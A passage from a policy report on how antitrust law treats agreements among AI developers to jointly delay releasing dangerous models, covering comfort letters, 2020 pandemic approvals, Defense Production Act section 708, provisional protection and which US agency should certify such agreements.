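An informal letter mainly restrains the authority that sent it. The CMA states that its guidance is not a definitive view of an agreement's legality, so a customer can still ask a court to find the agreement illegal. The old comfort letters had the same weakness. A Dutch letter offers especially weak protection if it relies on benefits to society. ACM has promised not to act against some environmental agreements even if they conflict with the Commission's reading of Article 101, but a court may prefer the Commission's reading.

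Authorities in other countries may be openly hostile to sustainability agreements. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority opened a cartel investigation into the Soy Moratorium, under which traders refused to buy soy from parts of the Amazon deforested after 2008. The authority later suspended the agreement during the investigation, even though Brazilian ministries had signed it.

In the United States, four truck makers had agreed with California's air regulator to follow its emissions rules. They had to abandon that partnership in 2025 after an FTC investigation, even though a public agency was part of it. The FTC and the Justice Department also backed a lawsuit in which Texas and other states accuse BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using climate alliances to reduce coal output. Plaintiffs could similarly describe a coordinated delay as a joint cut in output for a public purpose.

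European customers who win in court can generally recover only their actual loss, so companies can accept some risk of a private suit. American customers can claim treble damages, and a letter from the British or EU competition authority would not reduce the award. If published, the letter could also help American plaintiffs, as a business review letter could.

De Brauw advises companies to limit an agreement's geographical scope where necessary. That may work for a port operator, which can buy electric vehicles for Rotterdam without changing anything in Los Angeles. It would not work for the 60-day delay, since an attacker could use the American release.

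## How fast can competitor agreements be approved in an emergency?

The CMA took 13 months to answer the builders' merchants, but in the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020, governments cleared much larger agreements between competitors in days. American officials issued their letters faster, Australia's authority gave interim approval, and British ministers suspended part of competition law for whole industries. The United States also has a statute for such situations, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which protects companies far better than a letter does, but officials have needed months to use it.

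### The approvals of 2020

On 24 March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC announced a faster process for issuing their usual letters to companies that wanted to work together against the pandemic, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2020). The Justice Department promised to resolve requests about public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving all the information it needed. Because officials often had to ask for more, Arnold & Porter (2020) thought companies were unlikely to get an answer within a week of first contact. The agencies' *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* also reminded companies that competitors can cooperate in many ways without breaking antitrust law.

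Five distributors of medical supplies, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, wanted to work with federal agencies to get protective equipment and medicines to hospitals sooner. The Antitrust Division sent them a favourable letter on 4 April, 11 days after announcing the procedure. The distributors had promised not to use the project to raise prices or reduce output. In July the Division cleared a plan by Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and four other companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. The companies wanted to prepare factories before anyone knew which treatments would work, and they agreed not to discuss prices.

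In Australia, the ACCC gave supermarkets interim authorisation in late March, within days of an application by the supermarket chain Coles. The authorisation allowed them to coordinate with one another, suppliers and transport companies to keep shops stocked, but not to agree on retail prices.

British ministers went further, using their power under the Competition Act 1998 to exclude agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. In late March they issued orders covering groceries and health services, and backdated both to 1 March. Companies had to notify the government of each agreement but did not have to wait for approval. Supermarkets could agree on opening hours and on how much of a product each shopper could buy, but the order did not let them share information about costs or prices.

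Almost all these agreements aimed to get more goods to the people who needed them, so they are weak precedents for a coordinated delay. The British order for dairy companies, which ministers announced in April, is a closer one. It let the companies cooperate to reduce production temporarily, because cafés had closed and farmers were pouring milk away. But the dairy companies were cutting production of milk they couldn't sell, whereas customers would want the models that the 60-day agreement holds back.

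### The steps in section 708

The American letters of 2020 did not protect the distributors from private suits, but this hardly mattered because few hospitals would sue over masks that arrived early. Section 708 is for cooperation that carries more legal risk. It lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" under government supervision and gives them a defence in court. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure, which is run by an official referred to here as the sponsor.

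| Step | Who acts | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or its preparedness programmes | President | None |
| Choice of a sponsor, who must hold a post that requires Senate confirmation | President | None |
| Consultation before any talks with industry | Sponsor consults the Attorney General and the FTC; the Attorney General must approve the talks | 10 days |
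| Rules for making and carrying out agreements | Sponsor, with the Attorney General's approval | 30 days after publication, unless the sponsor's agency already has rules |
| Meetings to draft the agreement | Sponsor chairs; the Attorney General and the FTC chair attend or send delegates | 7 days' public notice |
| Approval | Sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary; the Attorney General finds that nothing less anticompetitive would reasonably do | None |

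An agency that already has rules for voluntary agreements could in theory approve one in under three weeks, but an agency without rules must write them first. The Energy Department did so in August 2025 with *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act*, an interim rule that took effect 30 days after publication.

The Attorney General must consult the FTC before approving the talks, the rules and the agreement, but the FTC has no veto. The Attorney General has no deadline for approval, and if the Attorney General does nothing, the agreement never takes effect.

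After an agreement is approved, a federal employee must attend every meeting the companies hold to carry it out, and the companies must keep records that the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC can inspect. The public can also attend, unless the sponsor closes a meeting for reasons such as secrecy. The agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew it, and either can change or end it sooner.

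### The defence in court

Section 708 gives companies a defence to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, so they could use it against all four kinds of plaintiff who might sue over the 60-day delay. The companies must prove that they followed the rules and acted within the scope of the approved agreement. They lose the defence if the plaintiff shows that they acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws".

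This would suit AI developers better than the AI security bill, because the defence depends mainly on the terms of a written agreement rather than on each company's motives.

The defence also protects the talks in which companies develop an agreement, even if officials never approve the result. This is close to the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei requested. But the President must have initiated the agreement, and officials must actively supervise it, so the work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already begun by September 2026 would not qualify.

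Section 708 also gives a company a defence to claims for breach of contract if the main cause of the breach was something it did during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. A developer might need this defence if carrying out such an agreement made it late in delivering a new model to a hospital, though it would still have to limit the hospital's losses as far as possible.

### Medical supplies and munitions

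On 27 March 2020 the President delegated the power to make pandemic agreements under section 708 to the secretaries of health and homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, led the work and held a public meeting on 21 May. Its agreement on the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies took effect on 17 August, 143 days after the delegation, even though FEMA already had rules for such agreements. The agreement was only a framework, and companies needed separate plans for particular products.

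The worst early mask shortages had ended months before August. By then, the distributors had done much of their urgent work under the Division's letter of 4 April, which came four months earlier but gave them weaker protection.

The Pentagon took even longer to begin using section 708 for munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, its head of industrial base policy, said that starting a voluntary agreement was one of his first tasks when he arrived in September 2025 and that it had taken nine months, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). The President made the required finding on 11 June 2026, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains, and left the Secretary of War to meet the consultation and approval requirements (Federal Register (2026)). After nine months, only the first two steps in the table were complete.

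The Pentagon was short of missiles but did not face a deadline of a few days, so nine months is not a fair measure of how fast section 708 could work. Still, the waits Congress wrote into the statute were a small part of that time. Officials also have to agree among themselves that they want an agreement, choose its members and settle its terms.

Cadenazzi wanted to put every maker of solid rocket motors in one room and let suppliers "essentially collude" on supply chain problems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026). He expected them to discuss matters such as engineering, materials and certification, and told reporters that these conversations could not happen without a legal framework.

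### Could section 708 cover AI?

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is in force in December 2026 and has no expiry date. It is one of four provisions that the act's general expiry does not affect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the rest of the act is due to lapse on 11 December. A stopgap funding law, signed on 2 September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), moved the general expiry to that date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

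A lapse would still cause trouble, because the act's definition of national defence and the power to issue temporary rules without first taking public comments would both expire. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill to renew the expiring parts until 2031, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill (Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026)).

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to use section 708 for an AI safety agreement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a different part of the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

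The President could probably make the required finding about a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, because the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. It is less clear that companies may use a voluntary agreement to hold back a model. Until 2009, agreements had to serve defence through preparedness programmes and expanding production and supply. Congress then removed that requirement, so an agreement now need only "help provide for the national defense". That wording seems broad enough for a coordinated delay, but a subscriber who sued would point out that the section's title still refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply".

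Participants must also be reasonably representative of their industry. An agreement among four large developers might fail that test if it left out smaller ones that wanted to join.

Section 708 has a faster procedure for extreme cases, but it would become available too late for the 60-day delay. If an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure, the President can personally decide that a particular agreement is necessary. The sponsor may then skip the ten-day consultation, and the rules and meeting notices can follow as soon as practicable. The Attorney General must still approve the talks in advance. Developers could use this procedure after an AI model had helped someone shut down a power grid, but not to prevent the model's release.

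### A danger discovered on Monday

Suppose the developer in the earlier case discovers on Monday that its new model can disable a power grid, while two rivals are due to release similar models on Friday.

The pandemic approvals were quick partly because officials understood the products. They knew what masks were for, and hospitals could tell them how many more they needed. An antitrust lawyer who is told that an AI model can disable a power grid has no similar way to check. A promise to answer within seven days of receiving complete information would help little, because the missing information would be the evidence of danger. CAISI could reduce this problem if it had already tested the model or earlier versions of it and had agreed with the developers in advance on what counts as a failed test.

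The scope could be as narrow as it was in 2020. The three developers could limit their agreement to named models and one capability, and promise not to discuss prices, customers or other products. Officials could also join every call, as section 708 requires. That would take a few people for a few days. Such supervision is easier to arrange quickly than a market study, and it partly makes up for what officials don't yet know.

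It is harder to guarantee that an approval for AI safety will be short. A shortage is visibly over when shops are full again, but there may be no way to tell when a model has become safe. Developers might sincerely ask for another 60 days, and then another. A fixed end date helps only if officials are willing to let the approval expire while some doubt remains.

The best way to get fast approval is to do most of the work beforehand. Since 1997, shipping companies have had a standing agreement under section 708 that lets the military call on their vessels in an emergency. In an ordinary year, with months for review, AI developers could likewise agree on the test, the rules for meetings and the maximum delay. The only question left for the emergency would be whether a particular model had crossed the threshold. An unexpected kind of danger would still need a new decision.

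### Did emergency cooperation do harm?

There is little good evidence on whether the 2020 agreements harmed competition. Section 708 requires the Attorney General and the FTC to study such agreements, and the Attorney General to report to Congress every year. But the pandemic also moved many prices, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of a few months of cooperation. The bans on discussing prices probably removed the largest risk, but companies may have learned things about their rivals' capacity that stayed useful afterwards.

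Emergency powers can outlast the emergency that prompted them. FEMA's agreement could run for five years, until August 2025, although the federal public health emergency ended in May 2023. In autumn 2021, British ministers relaxed competition law again, first for fuel suppliers during a shortage of lorry drivers and then for carbon dioxide producers. Australia gave the ACCC new emergency powers in 2026. Each of these decisions may have been sensible, but governments found these powers convenient once they had used them.

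AI developers could have a stronger reason than grocers to prolong an emergency. A supermarket with empty shelves loses sales, so it wants the shortage to end, but a developer whose rivals have all stopped developing new models can keep selling its existing ones at the same price.

### Provisional protection

Developers who cannot wait for a full review need protection that begins before it ends. Existing procedures do this in different ways.

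| Procedure | What it protects before a final decision | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Section 708 | Talks to develop the agreement, but not the agreement itself | The talks stay protected |
| Australian interim authorisation | The agreement itself | Protection ends for later conduct only |
| Notification to the European Commission before 2004 | The agreement, but only from fines and with no deadline | The Commission could fine later conduct |

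The Australian model is the most useful for a coordinated delay, because protecting talks alone would not stop an imminent release. Congress could let a single named official grant provisional protection, with a deputy available at all hours. A commission that has to meet and vote would be too slow. The official should only have to find that there is credible evidence of a serious danger, that a rival's release could cause the same harm, and that the companies have agreed to nothing broader than a delay. Whether the delay is justified should not have to be decided at this stage.

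A researcher's first call to warn a rival about a dangerous capability restricts nothing, so Congress could protect the call from the moment it is made, as long as the companies tell the government within a day. Only a promise to hold back a model would need an official's permission.

Provisional protection must also be clearly shorter than the delay. If protection lasted 60 days, a 60-day delay would be over before anyone reviewed it, so the provisional decision would be the only one. With a 21-day limit, the full decision could still affect the remaining 39 days. The deadline would be tight, but the reviewers would already have the test results and an official who had attended the companies' meetings. If they did not decide in time, protection should lapse, though Congress could allow one extension if the official published reasons for it.

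The hardest choice is whether a refusal should also cancel protection for what companies did before it. In the earlier example, a 60-day delay costs ten million subscribers $20 million. If officials refused approval after 21 days, the subscribers would have lost about $7 million (20 × 21/60). If the refusal also cancelled the earlier protection, a court could triple that to an award of $21 million. No cautious general counsel would accept provisional protection on those terms, because the company would be at risk whenever it could not predict the officials' decision.

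The companies should therefore keep their protection for what they did before the refusal, as ocean carriers do, and be free to release their models at once. Subscribers would lose $7 million, or 70 cents each, which seems a fair price for time to examine a model that might disable a power grid. But if the companies had hidden evidence or exaggerated the danger, that loss would be unfair, and their protection should be void from the start, like an export certificate obtained by fraud.

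Developers might still be tempted to declare an emergency whenever a delay suited them. Allowing only one provisional grant per model would limit this, as would publishing how many grants each company had requested and how many ended in refusal.

If the government refuses approval, a delay can end within hours, but the companies will still know what they told one another. A developer that has learned a rival's launch date or the weak points of that rival's next model can use the information for months. During the provisional period, the companies should therefore exchange only the test result and the names of the models on hold, and send everything else to the government.

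## Which US agency should certify AI safety agreements?

Congress has not chosen an agency for an official who could protect an emergency delay at short notice. The five candidates are the Justice Department, the FTC, the Commerce Department working with CAISI, a national security body such as the National Security Agency (NSA), and a new regulator. The agency would have to judge how much an agreement harms competition and how much danger it prevents, but the agencies that know most about either competition or AI know little about the other.

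| | Justice Department | FTC | Commerce with CAISI | NSA | New regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present power to clear agreements, apart from section 708 | Business review letters | Advisory opinions | Certificates for exports only | None | None |
| Knowledge of competition | Strong | Strong | Some, from export certificates | Little | Must hire it |
| Knowledge of AI | Little | Little | Strong, from testing models | Strong on cyberattacks | Must hire it |
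| Access to classified information | Yes, through its national security staff | Little | Some | Full | Depends on the statute |
| Other work that could conflict | Cartel cases need the same staff | Consumer cases against the same developers | Promotes the industry and restricts its exports | Has its own uses for powerful models | Depends on who funds it |

The table has no row for independence because the President can now remove the head of any of the four existing agencies. FTC commissioners used to have legal protection against dismissal, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot give them such protection, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

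### Approving models and approving agreements

Most plans that officials and companies proposed in 2026 would have the government review AI models. They contain little about agreements between developers.

In June President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and that officials from several parts of the administration will review it. The administration does not plan to publish the framework.

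*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several bills in Congress on the same subject and cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the White House was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry input. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. The legislation would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

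| Plan | Who would act | What they would deal with |
|---|---|---|
| AI security bill | The Justice Department receives a notice | Coordinated delays, which nobody approves |
| Voluntary framework | The NSA director chooses the models; various officials review them | Models |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A civilian-led federal system | Development and deployment of models |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | A federal testing framework | Models before deployment, and reports of incidents |
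| White House idea reported in July | An independent regulator | Models |
| Amodei's November plan | The government, with outside testers | Training and models |

House drafts would also write CAISI into law, but that alone would not let it approve an agreement. None of the plans in the table gives any agency that power.

Approval of a model would not protect the 60-day agreement. CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during a limited release of about two weeks, but a White House official said that the government had given no "green light" and that none was required. Even formal approval would settle only whether OpenAI could release that model, not whether four rivals may agree to wait or whether their agreement is broader than necessary to address the danger.

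Amodei's plan could make some agreements unnecessary. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a "speed limit" among the plan's five principles, meant to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. A developer that waits because a statute requires it has not agreed to anything with a rival, so it does not violate Section 1. But developers would still need clearance to agree to do more than the statute required, or to agree to act before Congress passed it.

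AI developers may soon want to make a safety agreement. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. That would be an agreement between competitors about how good their products may become.

### Moats and motives

Many critics think no agency should have the power to exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

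Ferguson also thinks that competition between model developers works well. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he cited nearly weekly releases as evidence and worried more about chips, power and construction. Because he treats frequent releases as a sign of competition, he will not easily accept an agreement to delay them.

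The administration's "moat-digging" remark suggests that it also suspects large developers of wanting rules and exemptions that protect them from smaller rivals. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and that the company was preparing to go public. According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

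Amodei (2026) replied to such charges in advance in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when this brought accusations of hype or regulatory capture, and had tried to put "prudence over profit". His November plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training. Some support comes from people with less to gain. More than 1,100 researchers and executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a July petition asking the government to back tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

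A sincere plan can still protect its author's market share, so sincerity doesn't fully answer the moat objection. Whom the plan restricts matters more. The objection is serious if every developer must pay for extensive testing, because the cost would be a small part of Google's budget but could ruin a start-up. The 60-day agreement binds only the four companies that sign it. They keep their positions relative to one another, but everyone else gets 60 days to catch up. An official certifying the agreement would mainly have to make sure that it didn't become a condition for selling AI.

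Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Structured talks could accomplish a good deal under present law, since developers can exchange technical warnings under rules like CyberPoint's. But without an exemption, developers could not safely promise each other to hold back models, so the proposal postpones the hardest case. That may be wise if one distrusts the officials who would decide it now.

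### The two antitrust agencies

The Justice Department has the best legal starting point. It already has a role in export certificates and section 708 agreements, and it would have one under the AI security bill. Its lawyers know how companies use harmless-looking agreements to exchange prices.

Its leaders have also shown some interest in the problem. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said that his staff discussed AI companies' information-sharing and collaboration "every single day". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that he was open to "creative solutions" as long as the Division kept cracking down on unlawful collaboration.

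The FTC enforces the same law, and describes itself as the only federal agency that the law directs both to protect consumers and to promote competition in most of the economy (FTC, 2026). This could be an advantage, because its staff are used to asking whether a product is dangerous or deceptive as well as whether it is expensive. But in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, Koenig (2026) reports Ferguson telling senators in April that the agency should not become an overarching regulator for AI. Congress could give the job to an unwilling agency, but would probably get slow, reluctant decisions.

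Neither agency can tell whether a model is dangerous. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thinks that weighing safety against competition is beyond the agencies' expertise and remit, and fears that accepting safety as a justification would lead to demands to accept many other social goals. Congress could extend their remit with one sentence of legislation and exclude other goals by listing the dangers that count, but giving them the expertise would be harder.

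### Commerce as promoter and controller

The Commerce Department has the technical knowledge that the antitrust agencies lack, and it has some experience weighing competition from issuing export certificates. It also has more ways to pressure applicants than any other candidate agency.

Earlier in 2026, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, joined the talks in June about restoring access to them, and the administration lifted the controls around the end of that month. CAISI, which tests models and would assess Anthropic's claims about danger, therefore took part in negotiating whether Anthropic could sell its products abroad.

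Suppose Anthropic and three rivals then apply to Commerce for a certificate. An official suggests a delay of 30 days instead of 60, because the department wants American models to reach foreign customers before Chinese ones do. Anthropic might think 30 days is too short for the tests, but it would hesitate to argue with a department that had recently stopped its exports. Conversely, officials who wanted to hold back a particular model could hint that its developer should join a "voluntary" agreement.

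Commerce's two roles may not always distort its decisions. By restricting exports, the department has at least shown that it will act against the industry it promotes. But an applicant could never be sure which role had influenced the decision in its case, and a rival that lost would assume the decision was biased.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Fall left after three months, and the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body within Commerce, took over as acting director. A developer negotiating a standing agreement with CAISI over the course of a year might have to start again with someone new.

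### A national security body

Under Trump's June order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the tests for this may be classified. This gives the NSA a strong claim to at least part of the certification work, because an antitrust lawyer who is not allowed to see the tests cannot judge whether a cyber-capability threshold covers only dangerous models.

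Secrecy is a serious drawback when an agency must judge whether an agreement harms competition. Customers and smaller rivals supply much of the evidence of harm, as the Australian procedure shows, and they can't comment on an agreement they aren't allowed to read. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the voluntary framework. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

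Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also objects to the secrecy, though her bill would create more formal oversight. She argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Her argument is stronger for agreements than for models. A test that reveals how to attack a power grid has to stay secret, but most terms of an agreement to delay models can be public. The public can know that four companies will hold back certain models for up to 60 days without knowing what the tests look for. The NSA could therefore confirm a threat in secret while another agency decided openly whether the agreement was acceptable.

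### A new regulator

The independent regulator that the White House was reportedly considering would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates parts of the financial industry through a code the industry develops. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA. This design could attract engineers who would not work for government salaries, and would let the rules change as quickly as the technology.

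*With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024) recommended a similar system, in which the government supervises while companies and civil society develop binding safety standards. But it said the collaboration should not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition, a condition that a coordinated delay cannot meet. It also cites the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers as an example of enforceable standards. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that was then part of that code. An industry body can put good safety rules and anticompetitive ones in the same document, so somebody outside the industry has to tell them apart.

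Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, is more dismissive. When asked in October 2026 about a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, she called large technology companies' self-regulation "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

Her criticism applies especially to certification. If developers helped run the body that approved their delays, its decisions would be partly agreements between competitors. The federal agency supervising that body would then have to examine each delay afresh, so two bodies would decide the same question.

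Congress could instead create an ordinary federal commission, but after *Slaughter* it could not make the commissioners independent of the President. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains, but it would be hard to persuade judges that an AI regulator is like a central bank. A new commission would take years to hire its staff and learn its work, and would still have no more legal independence than the Justice Department has today.

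### Political influence on antitrust cases

The Justice Department's recent record gives applicants and objectors reason to worry. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Trends* (2026) summarises the allegations in two cases.

The first concerned Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment. According to press reports, the Antitrust Division's career staff opposed a settlement. The Attorney General's office overruled the Division after meetings with political staff, and no career antitrust lawyer signed the final settlement.

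In the second case, the department and a group of states had sued Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. After contacts with the White House Counsel's office, the department settled mid-trial in March 2026. Live Nation agreed to give up 13 amphitheatres but kept Ticketmaster. More than 30 state attorneys general refused to settle and won a unanimous jury verdict on every count.

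Semafor reported that lobbyists close to Trump's movement had pressed the antitrust team's superiors to end the case, and that the administration had ousted Gail Slater, the Division's head. Assefi, who replaced her, said he was "very proud" of the settlement and that lobbying was nothing new. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the Division in June 2026 without a formal announcement.

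None of this proves corruption. A settlement secures some remedy at once, a jury might have found for Live Nation, and political appointees are entitled to overrule their staff. But the verdict suggests that the department gave up a case it could have won. A well-connected company has reason to think that a meeting at the White House would help it more than a good argument to the Division.

The FTC offers little protection from political influence. Trump fired its Democratic commissioners, and Democratic senators questioned the remaining Republicans about their independence at a hearing in April (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). The agency also let the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG merge only if they promised not to steer advertisers away from publishers because of the publishers' "political or ideological viewpoint", unless a client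 asked for this. Ferguson defended the condition as a remedy for possible collusion.

That precedent should concern AI developers. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies might break consumer law by designing chatbots to serve "ideological objectives". If the agency could also grant antitrust immunity, it might ask developers to change what their models say about politics before it would certify an agreement on cyberattacks. Congress should allow only conditions that reduce the named danger or protect competition.

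The Live Nation case also shows a drawback of full immunity. State attorneys general could correct the federal settlement because they had their own right to sue. In another case, eight states sued to block the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna, and a court halted further integration even though the Justice Department had cleared the deal. A certificate that barred all state suits would remove the one check that worked in both cases.

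### Are antitrust enforcers harder to capture?

A common argument for choosing an antitrust agency over a specialist one is that industries capture their regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each gain enough from a favourable rule to pay for lobbyists and experts, while each customer loses too little to organise against it.

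The 60-day delay fits this well. Subscribers who each lose two dollars are unlikely to go to Washington to object, but four developers could each spend millions on an application. A specialist AI regulator would hear from those four every week, depend on them for information, and employ people who might later want to work for them. An antitrust agency deals with hundreds of industries, so no single one matters as much to its staff.

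Even if no one industry dominates an antitrust agency's daily work, the agency may be only partly protected from influence. Two studies suggest that it can be influenced through the politicians who control it. Faith, Leavens and Tollison, in *Antitrust Pork Barrel* (1982), found that the FTC tended to rule more favourably on companies from the districts of legislators who sat on the committees overseeing it. Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao found a similar pattern in merger reviews in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020). Both findings are correlations, and companies in such districts may differ in other ways.

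The record of sector regulators is also less clear than the argument assumes. The burden of proof and the short deadline would have discouraged even an agency hostile to the carriers from suing, so the FMC's single lawsuit in 24 years doesn't show that the carriers had captured it.

AI differs helpfully from Stigler's account because some of the likely losers have organised. Lau and colleagues report that more than 200 start-ups, investors and other companies launched the Little Tech Association in July 2026 to lobby for stronger competition policy. Its members would read every application that might shut them out of a market, but they would have less reason to object to a delay that binds only the four leaders. Someone else would still need to represent subscribers.

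### The choice

If Congress wants to use an existing agency, the Justice Department should make the competition decision, because no other candidate has both the knowledge needed and an established legal role. It should not decide alone how dangerous a model is. The department's weakness is that it is vulnerable to political influence, which Congress could reduce without adding much delay.

It could require the department to publish its career staff's recommendation with each decision, except for classified details. Political appointees could still overrule the staff, but they would have to say why. Rules like this depend on experienced staff, and Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* suggests that both antitrust agencies have been losing them.

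Congress could also let state attorneys general challenge a certificate in a single federal court within 30 days of publication. If none did, or if every challenge failed, the certificate would bind them all. Developers with a standing agreement would have a firm answer a year before they needed it, and California or Texas could still object if the department had approved a bad agreement as a favour.

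## How can a competition enforcer and a technical agency share the decision?

If the Justice Department judges the harm to competition, a technical agency still has to judge the danger. For the 60-day agreement, that agency would probably be CAISI, with the NSA's help on classified threats. Congress would have to decide how much power each agency has over the other, and it has four main options.

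| Arrangement | Speed | Accountability | If the agencies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrence: both must approve | The slower agency sets the pace | Each can blame the other for a refusal | The agreement fails |
| Substantial weight: one decides but must take the other's advice seriously | The deciding agency has to wait for the advice and answer it | One agency is responsible, and the public can compare its decision with the advice | The deciding agency prevails |
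| Right to comment: one decides after hearing the other | Fast, unless the comments come late | One agency is responsible, but it can brush the comments aside | The deciding agency prevails |
| Separate decisions on separate questions | Fast if both work at the same time | Each is responsible for its own answer, but neither for the result | They argue about whose question it is |

Requiring the concurrence of both agencies blocks more harmful agreements, but also more useful ones. Suppose each agency wrongly approves 20% of harmful agreements and wrongly rejects 20% of useful ones. If their mistakes are independent, both agencies approve only 4% of harmful agreements (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one rejects 36% of useful ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the agencies would rely on much of the same evidence, so both effects would be smaller.

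The effect of a veto also depends on whether silence counts as consent. The Justice Department is treated as concurring in an export certificate if it doesn't respond, whereas an agreement under section 708 can wait indefinitely for the Attorney General to act.

### Airline alliances

One way to share the decision is to let the technical agency decide and give the competition enforcer a right to comment. The Transportation Department can exempt agreements on international flights from antitrust law under 49 U.S.C. 41308 and 41309. It must notify the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, who can comment in writing and ask for a hearing but cannot block an approval.

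Under the U.S. Code's *Exemption from the antitrust laws*, the Transportation Department must reject an agreement that substantially reduces competition unless the agreement meets a serious transportation need or brings important public benefits, and no materially less anticompetitive alternative would do so. Foreign policy counts as a public benefit. An agreement approved under this exception automatically receives antitrust immunity, while other approved agreements receive it only if the public interest requires it. Opponents must prove the loss of competition and the existence of a less anticompetitive alternative, and the airlines must prove the benefits.

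In July 2008 Continental, then the fourth-largest US airline, applied to join nine members of the Star Alliance that already had antitrust immunity to coordinate with one another. It also planned a closer venture with three of them, United, Lufthansa and Air Canada, in which the four would set transatlantic prices together and share the revenue.

The slow review drew political pressure. In March 2009, Senator John Cornyn of Texas, where Continental had a hub, wrote in a question to the nominee to lead the Antitrust Division that the two departments had had sufficient time (Varney 2009, *Answers to Questions for the Record*). The Transportation Department tentatively approved most of the request on 7 April but kept existing limits on the immunity for flights from Toronto to Chicago and San Francisco. The Justice Department objected at length on 26 June, 80 days later, and its intervention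 held up a final order due on 31 May, according to Business Travel News (2009). The Transportation Department issued the final order on 10 July.

The case took 352 days, based on the dates in the Department of Transportation's *DOT Aviation Antitrust Immunity Cases*. *49 USC 41710* gives the department about six months after submission to decide, or twelve if it orders an evidentiary hearing.

### The fare evidence

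The Justice Department was mainly concerned about passengers on nonstop flights. Continental and a Star partner were the only airlines with daily nonstop service from New York to Copenhagen, Geneva, Lisbon and Stockholm, and two of only three with such service to Zurich. With immunity, they could stop competing on those routes.

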